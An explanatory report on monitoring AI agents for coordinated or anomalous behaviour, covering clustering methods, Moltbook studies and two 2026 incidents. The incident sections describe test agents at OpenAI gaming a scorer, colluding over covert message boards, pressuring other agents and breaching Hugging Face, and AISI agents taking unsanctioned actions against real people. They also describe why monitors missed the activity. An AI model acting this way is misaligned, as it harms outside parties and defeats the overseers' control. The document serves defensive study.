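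On a test bench with 12 artificial agents, two rules based only on behaviour flagged every non-agent twin. The researchers' own detector, which also identifies the remote service, flagged no twins and found every agent in most of the five repetitions. The test was small and ran on a single computer. If an AI provider shares its network addresses with other companies, the detector can recognise the connection only for the one to five minutes that Windows stores the provider's name.

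A twin differs from an agent in what it is connected to, not in whether anyone has approved it. Canale's simulated company has a closer example of how permission matters. Engineers there can grant themselves emergency access to live systems, which is part of their job if there has been an incident. Otherwise, the simulation counts it as an attack. The commands can be the same in both cases, and the evidence that distinguishes them is in the incident records.

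Records of who is on call and who owns which device reduce false alarms. When Canale withheld the on-call list, false alarms from tuned rules rose from 67 to 76 a day. Withholding the list of device owners increased false alarms from combined signals from 31 to 51 a day, though recall at a limit of ten false alarms a day hardly changed.

For agents, the corresponding records cover the task an agent received, the person it acted for, its permissions and any approved changes. If the shop's owner had approved the switch to the backup, a monitor with access to that approval could suppress the alert. Without that access, more behavioural features would not help.

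### Deciding what is normal for an agent

Many organisations have not yet established what their agents normally do. In the survey mentioned above, by Abnormal AI, 43.6% of 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees had difficulty defining normal behaviour for agents, according to IT Brew. Abnormal AI sells behavioural security products, so it has an interest in showing that customers need help with this.

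According to Help Net Security, nearly half of the respondents said their organisations were not at all effective at setting and maintaining baselines for agents, while about two in five said theirs were very or extremely effective. These are self-assessments, and the survey did not test any baselines. About 76% said they kept baselines for user logins, but only around half did so for AI agents. Respondents most often named false alarms and the difficulty of defining normal activity as obstacles to wider use of baselines.

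Part of the difficulty is administrative. Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that many organisations lack a good overview of the agents they run. She recommends listing every agent and giving each one an owner, who would define what is normal for it.

Short-lived agents make this harder. A security chief quoted in the survey described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A team might see the network traffic but be unable to tell which agent caused it, especially if another process started the agent for a single job. Such an agent leaves no history of its own to learn from. Its operator would need a shared baseline for all agents in the same role, and a log of which process started each one and for what task.

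## Clustering large populations to find coordinated groups

Agents that change their behaviour together can mask one another from a detector that looks for individual odd records. Researchers studying large populations have therefore looked for groups of accounts that resemble one another more than independent accounts should. They have done this with players of an online game, users of a chatbot and the agents on Moltbook.

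### Bots that move together in an online game

In online role-playing games, some people use unauthorised programs to run several characters at once and collect in-game money, which they sell for real money. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Mining Collectively-Behaving Bots in MMORPGs*, looked for such characters in *Lineage W*, a game released by their employer, NCSOFT. Without labelled examples of bots, they searched for groups of at least four characters that behave alike throughout a session.

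The game records each character's position once a minute, or 1,440 times in a full day. The distance between two positions is weak evidence of whether the characters are in the same group, because characters can teleport and some separate dungeons use the same coordinates. For example, if two bots are hunting together and one dies, revives in the village and heads back, a stranger crossing the hunting ground can be closer to the surviving bot than its partner is.

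Kim and colleagues dealt with this by learning which places belong together:

1. They divided the map into small cells and larger zones. A character can cross about one zone a minute.
2. They cut each path into pieces of 32 steps and split every piece into two halves. A neural network learned to give the two halves similar vectors, and to give dissimilar vectors to halves of unrelated pieces. Places that players visit in the same stretch of play therefore end up close together, however far apart they are on the map.
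3. The trained network turned each character's day, including the time of every position, into a single vector.
4. DBSCAN clustered these vectors, with MinPts set to 4.

The researchers first set the radius in the usual way, at the point where the sorted distances to near neighbours level off, but this grouped characters with fairly different paths. They then chose a stricter radius, the 5% quantile of the distances between each character and its four nearest neighbours. They recalculate it after each training run because retraining the network can change the scale of the vectors.

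The suspects are the characters in DBSCAN's dense clusters, because independent people would hardly ever follow the same route at the same times all day. The noise points are the ordinary players, who differ in where, when and how they like to play. This is the reverse of most anomaly detection, which treats the noise points as suspects.

On 26,136 paths from one week in July 2023, the number of suspects depended heavily on the quantile:

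| Quantile for the radius | Characters flagged | Share of all | Overlap with nearest cluster member | Separate owners per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 928 | 3.6% | 0.36 | 1.01 |
| 0.10 | 1,932 | 7.4% | 0.32 | 1.08 |
| 0.15 | 3,031 | 11.6% | 0.29 | 1.11 |
| 0.20 | 4,109 | 15.7% | 0.27 | 1.14 |

The number of characters the tool flags rises almost in proportion to the quantile. The quantile therefore roughly sets how many characters are flagged, much like the contamination setting of an isolation forest, and the number flagged is not an estimate of how many bots there are.

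The last two columns show how Kim and colleagues checked the clusters without labels. To measure overlap, they took the cells that two characters visited in the same half-hour and divided the number both had visited by the number either had visited. The average was 0.36 for pairs in the same cluster and 0.0005 for other pairs. This confirms that the clusters contain similar paths, but it uses the same movement records as the clustering, so it can't show why the paths are similar.

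Network addresses and shared devices, which the clustering had not used, provide better evidence. The researchers used these records to estimate how many unconnected owners each cluster had. The average was 1.0079 at the strictest setting, equivalent to one cluster with two owners among about 126, and only 1.14 at the loosest. Many of the additional 3,181 characters were therefore probably bots that the strict setting had missed.

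Common ownership does not prove that a program was playing, since a family could share a connection. Game staff make the last check using a chart that the tool draws, with one row per character and a colour for each location. The chart shows whether the characters log in, move and log out together. Staff decide on bans themselves because a wrongly banned player may sue, and the company would then have to explain its evidence.

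### When similarity is suspicious

Treating dense clusters as suspicious, rather than outliers, avoids masking, because a cluster becomes denser and easier to find as more characters join it. But the method only works if independent characters differ from one another.

Agents built on the same language model may behave too similarly for clustering to pick out coordinated groups. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, copies of the same model tended to make the same errors. If a company ran a hundred copies of an invoice agent with the same prompt, DBSCAN might put all of them in one dense cluster on their first day. An overlap of 0.36 stands out in the game because the background overlap is only 0.0005, but it would be very weak evidence of coordination if independent copies of the invoice agent already had an overlap of 0.30.

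An operator could instead compare features that independent copies would not normally share, such as the exact second of an action or an arbitrary choice among equally good targets. Even these features can match because of a common cause rather than coordination. For example, if a database fails, every agent that uses it may switch to the backup within the same minute.

Agents can also coordinate by doing different things. One might search for a password while another distracts the checker with requests. Their vectors would be far apart, so a similarity-based method would miss them, although a graph of their messages might still show the links between them.

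### How Clio clusters conversations

For text, the best-known pipeline is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use its assistant Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe these steps:

1. A language model summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done.
2. An embedding model turns each summary into a vector.
3. K-means groups the vectors, often into thousands of clusters.
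4. A language model reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and a short description.
5. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, and analysts browse it on a map that they can colour by features such as size or growth.

Summarising conversations before clustering them allows two conversations to land in the same cluster even if they share few words. It also keeps the cost down to about $49 per 100,000 conversations. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. The test measured how well Clio sorts topics, which is easier than finding misuse.

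K-means places every conversation in some cluster, so membership alone is no reason for suspicion. The clusters that stood out in Anthropic's data had many accounts asking for nearly the same thing. In one large cluster, numerous accounts requested search-engine keywords on a single topic. No individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation. In another cluster, many accounts used an identical, complicated prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic also found several accounts with heavy traffic that were reselling access to Claude.

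In all three cases, authorised staff established the abuse by investigating the accounts, which Anthropic then removed. Tamkin and colleagues do not report how many suspicious clusters turned out to be harmless, so the method's precision is unknown. When run before the 2024 US elections, the method also produced clusters of ordinary activity, such as explaining how the political system works.

Clustering can also show where another detector makes mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared its ratings, cluster by cluster, with the flags from Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Among the exceptions, the classifiers often flagged harmless conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures and often missed translations of explicit texts. An operator could compare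 an agent monitor's flags with human judgements in the same way, to find types of work in which the monitor raises too many alarms.

Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it is unsuited to finding a single case of extreme misuse. In ordinary runs, Anthropic protects privacy by deleting clusters with too few accounts. It omits this step in safety runs, where authorised staff can trace a cluster back to its accounts. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

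### From conversations to agent transcripts

Clio was used on agents as early as October 2024, to cluster conversations in which a new version of Claude operated a computer. Later projects have adapted the method to longer transcripts, and most use it to find out what agents do, not whether they act together.

*TraceDance* (2026) closely follows the original. A model wrote one phrase for the subject and one for the type of task in each of 10,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and 10,000 with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. K-means sorted each set of phrases into 20 clusters, and a stronger model named the clusters and checked their coherence. The clusters describe what people asked for, so two agents with the same task would be in the same cluster even if one of them deleted a file without permission.

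Grouping transcripts by conduct requires summaries that describe conduct. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) borrows a method from the social sciences in which researchers attach conceptual labels to passages of text. Under its instructions, a model should write "re-examines same ground without advancing" instead of noting that the agent requested a directory three times. Such labels could group a coding agent with a travel agent that is stuck in a similar way. They also contain more interpretation, so the labelling model's errors directly affect the clusters.

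Having a language model read everything becomes expensive when agents run for hours. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes this as a weakness of Docent (2025) and similar products, which have a model read every transcript or only a sample. *Taxi*, built at the company Rival, embeds each step of a transcript directly and clusters the steps with k-means. A language model reads only a few steps from each cluster to name it. The transcript then becomes a sequence of cluster names, so analysts can look for unusual transitions as well as unusual steps.

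In *Taxi*'s simplest set-up, each new step joins the nearest existing cluster, so a new behaviour would get an existing cluster's label. Other set-ups reduce this risk by leaving a step unassigned if it fits no cluster's definition. Dar acknowledges that behaviour can drift away from an old set of clusters, and that *Taxi* currently needs modification to support groups of agents.

The importance of small clusters depends on the purpose of the analysis. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) clustered the final answers of an access-control system in which one agent directs two checkers. K-means produced one cluster of 58 answers, one of 37, and three with a single answer each. The user identified the largest cluster as the desirable outcome, and the analysis treated the three single answers as negligible. That may be reasonable when the goal is to improve typical performance, but in anomaly detection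 those three would have been the first answers to read. The example had no ground truth, so the user's judgement was the only check on the clusters.

### Accounts that act together on Moltbook

On Moltbook, a much larger population of agents can read and answer one another. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), Moltbook at one point claimed more than 2.8 million agents on its homepage. Agents register with a key and can optionally link to a human operator. Outside researchers can see the public posts, but they usually can't see who controls an account or what an agent read before it wrote.

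Several teams have searched these posts for coordination. Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies*, and *Agents in the Wild* (2026) each combine four signals of common control. Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *MoltGraph*, instead look for bursts of activity around one post or comment. Their results are hard to compare because the rules differ so much:

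| Study | What counts as a sign of coordination | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | extreme volume, posts less than a second apart, near-duplicate text, or more than ten agents on one thread within seconds | 115,232 of 174,458 agents (66.1%) |
| *Agents in the Wild* | identical text under different names, activity in the same ten-minute windows, numbered names, or replies to one's own posts | 3,734 of 27,270 agents (13.7%) |
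| Mukherjee and colleagues | at least five agents on one target within ten minutes | 5,479 episodes on posts |

Most of the flags that Lu and colleagues use to label accounts "coordinated puppets" are weak evidence of coordination. The rule for rapid posting flagged 98,504 agents, and the rule for duplicates flagged 80,960. Posting three times within a couple of seconds shows that a program is at work, which is expected on a platform for programs. The duplicate rule also flags agents that repeat themselves.

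Only one of the four signals specifically detects many accounts acting at the same moment. It applies DBSCAN to the times of posts in a thread, with a radius of five seconds and MinPts of 10. As in the game, dense clusters are treated as suspicious, and this signal flagged 27 agents. Requiring two signals instead of one lowers the share of agents flagged from 66.1% to 37.0%, and nearly all of the agents still flagged combine rapid posting with duplicates. Requiring three leaves 32 agents.

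Lu and colleagues inspected 200 randomly chosen flagged accounts and judged 94% of the flags to be correct. A reviewer can confirm from public posts that an account is repetitive and automated, but it is much harder to confirm that it shares a controller with another account. The researchers could not measure recall because no list of true puppets exists.

*MoltGraph*'s rule captures any sudden crowd. Mukherjee and colleagues stress that coordination is not inherently malicious and that fans of a topic can produce the same pattern. In their own data, for example, excluding accounts known to be involved in running the platform reduced the number of coordinated posts in their comparison from 5,479 to 2,375.

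They also combined such bursts with the platform's spam flags to create labels for training detectors. They call these labels weak because moderation can be late or wrong and no person has reviewed the labels. The number of episodes ranged from 2,058 to 7,485 depending on the settings, which varied from three to seven agents and used windows of five or ten minutes.

Coordinated posts received about six times as much engagement in their first five days as similar posts from the same community and period. Part of this difference follows from the definition, because a post counts as coordinated only if several agents engage with it in a short time. Coordinated posts also appeared about 3.4 times as often in periodic snapshots of Moltbook's feeds. Coordination may have pushed them up the feeds, but an interesting post would also attract many agents and rank highly.

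### Four accounts and a twelve-second gap

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) found a more convincing case by starting from the most active accounts. Four of them wrote 131,399 comments, about 32% of the comments in that part of the data. Comments from at least two of the four appeared on 877 posts, and the median gap between these comments was 12 seconds. Nearly all of this activity took place on 5 February 2026.

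Neither of the synchrony rules above would have flagged the four accounts alone, because one requires more than ten agents and the other five. A minimum group size helps avoid flagging coincidences but misses small groups like the one in the game.

The short gaps alone could arise without coordination, since four unrelated programs that each checked the list of newest posts every few seconds would also comment on the same posts in quick succession. The shared burst on one day is harder to explain by chance, and the two patterns together make coordination likely.

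Li first concludes that a single human controlled the four accounts, but the evidence does not show this. Comments from the same account were more varied than usual, with an average similarity of 0.157, compared with 0.258 for other accounts, and the four accounts did not resemble one another particularly closely. Li accepts that there may have been several operators, or one who deliberately varied the prompts. Login or payment records could settle the question, as the device records did for the game.

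### Human steering or the agents' own behaviour

Even a clearly formed group may not be emergent behaviour if people told the agents what to write. Researchers disagree about how much this matters on Moltbook. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) assumes no human users are in the interaction loop. Li cites security researchers who found about 17,000 human accounts behind 1.5 million registered agents, and a flaw that let people post as any agent.

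Li tries to separate the two by timing. Agents that run on OpenClaw wake up at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, and then decide whether to post. A person can prompt an agent at any time. Li therefore calculates the coefficient of variation of the time between an account's posts:

CoV = standard deviation of the intervals / mean interval

Posting intervals of 4, 4.5, 3.5 and 4 hours give a coefficient of variation (CoV) of 0.09, while intervals of 0.2, 0.3, 11 and 0.5 hours give about 1.5. Li counts accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as influenced by humans. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classified as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. The remaining 82% of all accounts had fewer than five posts, which was too few to classify.

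An agent can also post at irregular intervals without a person steering it. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time, independently of what it did before, its CoV is √(1 − p). An agent that posts on a quarter of these occasions has a CoV of 0.87, which puts it in the mixed range. It would need to post on more than three-quarters of them to count as autonomous. Conversely, a person can schedule prompts at regular intervals, which can make a human-steered agent look autonomous.

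Li's main check uses a shutdown of Moltbook, which went offline on 31 January after the security flaw became known and reset all the agents' access keys. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and concludes that agents steered by humans returned first.

This check has several problems. Every agent needed a person to enter a new key, so an early return does not distinguish steered agents from autonomous ones. Elsewhere, Li attributes a high share of regular accounts in the days after the restart to autonomous agents resuming first, which contradicts the main argument. The length of the shutdown is also uncertain, because Li gives it as 44 hours but the stated times are about 68 hours apart.

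The outage can also distort the measure. An agent might post exactly every four hours for three days before the shutdown and seven days after it. If the outage counts as one of its intervals, its CoV is about 1.1 for a 44-hour gap and 1.6 for a 68-hour gap, so this regular agent would count as influenced by humans. Early returners probably include many accounts from before the shutdown, so this effect alone could make them look irregular.

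Li also traced six themes that the press had covered, among them claims of consciousness, a religion about crustaceans and hostility to humanity. None of them started with an account that the method classed as autonomous. But only 15.3% of the classified accounts were classed that way, so six accounts drawn at random would include no autonomous ones 37% of the time. The finding is therefore only weak evidence of human authorship.

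Stronger evidence comes from the instruction file that Moltbook gave its agents. It suggested sharing "something you helped your human with today", and posts about "my human" became common. Such posts could form a cluster because all the agents had read the same file, even if no account had copied another or been prompted by its owner.

Clustering the texts did not settle whether accounts were being steered. Li applied HDBSCAN to embeddings of 226,938 posts and found 158 clusters. One contained 118 identical posts offering "karma for karma", all from accounts with very irregular timing. Another contained 9,091 posts on philosophy and technology, from a balanced mix of regular and irregular accounts. Li sees this contrast as support for the timing method, but a separate test based on promotional phrases and similar markers found no significant association between an account's content and its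 timing.

### A baseline for a population with no past

Moltbook had no earlier normal period to use as a baseline, so researchers had to find other comparisons. It grew from nothing to a large population within days, and its first week included a security breach and a shutdown.

Human networks are one possible baseline. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) uses them to examine whether Moltbook's structure arose from decentralised interaction or from central promotion. Lu and colleagues compared Moltbook with conference attendees, company emails, scientific co-authors and two online forums. One of their measures is close to 1 if the members of a discussion are about equally active across the platform, and lower if a few very active members dominate. Moltbook scored 0.41 and the conference 0.69, but the two forums and the co-authors scored 0.52 to 0.58. Using a forum instead of the conference as the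 baseline therefore makes the gap about 40% or 60% smaller, depending on the forum.

Moltbook also differs from the human networks in both its participants and its design, so such comparisons cannot separate the effects of the two. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the agents or the platform's feed caused the imbalance. To find out, they would need a second agent platform with a different design.

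A second option is to shuffle the data. Lu and colleagues randomly reassigned agents to discussions 1,000 times, keeping the number of discussions per agent and the size of each discussion the same. In the real data, the overlap between the agents' circles of contacts was 171 standard deviations above the shuffled average. Pure chance therefore cannot explain who meets whom. Shared interests, similar waking hours or a common feed could, so the result is no proof of coordination. (The paper also reports large deviations for how unequally active the agents are and for average discussion size, which is puzzling because the shuffling should leave both unchanged.)

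*MoltGraph*'s narrower comparison, with similar posts from the same community and period, controls for some of these causes but not for the quality of the post or what the agents had read elsewhere.

The operator of a population can improve on these methods by measuring how closely copies of its agents resemble one another when they cannot see each other's messages. Only similarity above that baseline would need an explanation. The operator's logs may also include what each agent had read and whether a person had prompted it, which public posts do not.

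## What the agent incidents of 2026 show about log monitoring

Outside researchers studying Moltbook could see only what agents posted publicly. Investigators of two incidents in July 2026 had fuller records, which in one case included the agents' written reasoning. In the larger incident, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the other, agents under test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

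### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to attack a piece of software through one specified flaw. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do, and it launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board they had set up in an internal store of software packages. About 700 joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, based these findings on six days of work at OpenAI's offices.

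The attack grew out of attempts to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among these. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Stuck agents looked for ways to trick the automated scorer, and searched Hugging Face's systems mainly for clues to how the scorer worked.

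METR credits the group with several results that a single agent probably could not have achieved. For example, some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments that would help others. Other agents recruited them, choosing those with little budget left and sometimes pressuring them. OpenAI had not intended the agents in this test to cooperate, but it had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool and believes that the habit carried over to improvised channels.

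### Who noticed, and when

The main dates, in UTC, were as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents in the package store |
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team observes an agent using the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool flags unusual scanning of OpenAI's research network |
| 4–5 July | Agent traffic makes the store unavailable, and OpenAI takes it offline |
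| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests with a rebuilt store |
| 8 July | Agents set up new message boards |
| 11 July | Agents obtain the first internal data from Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

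Hugging Face was the first to notice the breach of its systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company announced it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous agent, but did not know who was responsible. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

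OpenAI's alert of 19 July came more than eight days after the first breach and concerned agents' activity in OpenAI's own systems, not the breach. The link between the two emerged a day later, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face recognised two it had already replaced.

OpenAI could have acted much earlier. After the alert of 27 June, responders worked out that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the package store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. When the store failed a week later, incident-response leaders still didn't know about the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The existing detector had already led staff to the right explanation, so a more sensitive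 one would not have solved this problem.

### What the logs contained

METR worked with two main sources. The first was a copy of the part of the package store that held the main board. It had about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million began with a prefix that the agents used for their messages. Most of these were fragments of files. The second was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, often over millions of tokens.

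The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. Entries on the board had timestamps, but nobody could tell exactly when an agent had read a message or joined the attack. METR reconstructed the times from moments when an agent happened to see the current time, for instance in a website's reply. In a check on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

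The records also had gaps. Agents had started a different board five hours before the main one, and some exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the copied part of the store held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through it. METR took 100 random messages, found the action that had written each one in 93 cases, and concluded that the transcripts covered slightly more than 90% of the activity on the board. Agents may also adapt to being watched, which would make any log they can influence less reliable.

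Coverage this good was only possible in hindsight. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for known signs of the intrusion. They contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The later set came from a search for agents that had used the board, and to run it investigators had to know that the board existed and what its messages looked like.

### How investigators sorted the messages

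METR used text patterns and language models, not a clustering algorithm. The patterns mostly relied on the first few letters of a message, because agents had developed labels for questions, replies and results. For 7 to 13 July, they gave the following counts:

| Type of message | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 | 53% |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 27% |
| Results | 6,716 | 10% |
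| Coordination, such as claiming a task or vetoing an action | 3,810 | 5% |
| Automated logs | 3,115 | 4% |

There were also 5,161 files, and about 75,000 entries that fitted no pattern. METR believes most of these were further file fragments.

METR had GPT-5.6 Sol read all the transcripts in twelve sweeps, each looking for one kind of agent behaviour. The sweep for attacks on Hugging Face produced the figure of about 700 agents. Another model sorted messages into 56 lines of work, which METR merged into broader groups, partly because the model could not reliably tell two of them apart.

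The investigation used about $400,000 in computing credits, or about $300 per transcript, and the results still needed checking. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The judges in Advani's and Canale's experiments similarly tended to accept confident or plausible explanations.

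### Which group features would have moved

Neither METR nor OpenAI reports having tracked features such as density or synchrony during the attack. Their likely behaviour has to be inferred from the published counts:

| Feature | Probable change | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Agents linked by messages | from none to more than 50 | night of 8–9 July |
| Messages per hour | from none to about 400 | night of 8–9 July |
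| Main subject of the messages | from solving tasks to tricking the scorer | by 10 July |
| Share of the board's agents attacking Hugging Face | from about 20% to over 90% | 11 July |

The new channel would have been the earliest sign. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, about two days before Hugging Face's servers first released internal data. Operators could have recognised the problem without a statistical baseline, because agents meant to be isolated should have no links at all. Comparing permitted with observed interactions, as He, Wu and colleagues do, would have flagged the first exchange if the log had recorded it as an interaction.

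A monitor that counted messages in the official collaboration tool would have missed the messages that agents left in the package store. To catch them, it would have had to notice that agents were creating entries that did not correspond to any package, and that other agents were reading those entries. Until early July, many workloads also shared a login for the store, which would have made it hard to tell agents apart in its records. METR worked out which agents had written the messages by matching them with transcripts.

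The rising share of agents on one target would have been a later signal, because the sharp increase began at about 06:00 on 11 July, roughly an hour and a half after the first disclosure of data. An alert then could still have limited the damage, because agents did not run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers until about 16:00.

The size of this signal depends on which agents the monitor counts. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part, though some perhaps only briefly. If the test had 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them, so a monitor for the whole test might have missed a change that dominated the board. But a detector fitted only to the board's agents that afternoon would have treated the attack as normal and flagged the few agents that stayed out of it.

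Text similarity is harder to judge. The shared prefix and message formats would have formed obvious clusters in the store's records. Similarity between transcripts would probably have been a weaker sign of contact, because nearly all the agents ran on the same model and some had identical tasks, so their texts were likely to be similar anyway.

### Whether a baseline existed

There may have been no baseline for these features. The first runs in METR's data began only 26 hours before the main board appeared, while AWS recommends collecting two to four weeks of data. The package store was new, the research model was unreleased, and OpenAI had launched agents with widely varying budgets. An ExploitGym run also consists largely of attempts to attack software, so a detector trained on ordinary office agents would have flagged nearly everything.

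Older runs would have been a poor baseline because agents had been leaving messages in the package store since May. METR also sampled entries in the rebuilt store that lacked the message prefix. More than 90% appeared related to cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and fewer than 5% looked like ordinary use. An unsupervised detector fitted to those entries would have treated misuse as normal and might have flagged a legitimate download.

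OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, while the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. A monitor that tracked only the overall rate would have detected no drift.

Comparing tasks might have worked better than comparing periods. The board attracted mainly agents with unsolved tasks, so an operator could have compared their use of the store with that of agents whose tasks were solvable. The operator would have needed to know which tasks no model had solved, but not what normal behaviour had looked like a month earlier.

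### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), dates the unsanctioned activity to 25–28 July and states that the attempts failed and caused no known harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes one case in which an agent tried to get a software project's human maintainer to accept code, which the maintainer rejected.

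AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs across seven models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR cites the incident as another in which agents improvised message boards, so the runs may not have been entirely independent. Even so, an average over all 122 runs would probably have changed little.

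Unsanctioned actions were rarer still as a share of all actions. If we assume, for illustration, that each run had 200 actions, about one action in 1,300 was unsanctioned. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would then have raised at least 12 false alarms for every true one. Comparing models, as *Hodoscope* does, might have been more efficient, because most of the unsanctioned actions came from one model.

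The unsanctioned actions would also have been hard to tell from permitted ones. Using the internet was part of the test, and according to Pinsent Masons, the agents had not been explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing online. Whether an action was acceptable could depend on who owned the system the agent was accessing, which a feature vector of tool calls and durations would not include.

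AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, when its general monitoring picked up unusual data transfers leaving its systems. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that the institute contained the incident within about an hour. However, the first actions may have gone unnoticed for up to three days, and the count of 19 came from the later investigation rather than the alarm.

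### Transcripts that nobody was watching

In both incidents, the automated alerts came from network and computer system monitoring, which detected scanning, an outage, unusual account activity and data transfers. None came from the agents' transcripts, although these were often explicit about what the agents were doing. One of OpenAI's agents wrote in its reasoning, "There is a shared message board ... We've found other agents!"

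OpenAI already had language models that monitored such reasoning, but it mainly applied them to its staff's use of coding agents, not to research tests. As a result, no monitor checked the evidence in the logs while the attack could still have been prevented. OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

That claim is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed the board, but it is weak evidence of how the monitor will perform on the next incident. OpenAI made the claim after studying this incident, and says hindsight had improved its ability to find such behaviour. It does not report how often the monitor would have raised false alarms on other cybersecurity tests, where talk of breaking into systems is normal.

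### Changes to OpenAI's monitoring

OpenAI has announced several changes since the attack:

- It has extended the monitoring of reasoning and actions to training and testing of its frontier models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has access to tools.
- The monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The most severe alerts page them at any hour.
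- If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a page is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.
- It is building a common baseline of monitoring for accounts, networks and control systems across its research environments, and adding sensors that look for anomalies on individual machines.
- It is writing rules for when staff must escalate an alert. Unauthorised coordination between agents is one of the triggers.

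The rule on pausing addresses what went wrong on 27 June, when staff understood the alert but let the run continue. It also makes false alarms more disruptive, since an alert that nobody can resolve in half an hour now stops an experiment. In a test with 20,000 agents, one false page per 1,000 runs would give staff 20 false alarms to investigate. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop tests automatically if paged staff do not respond.
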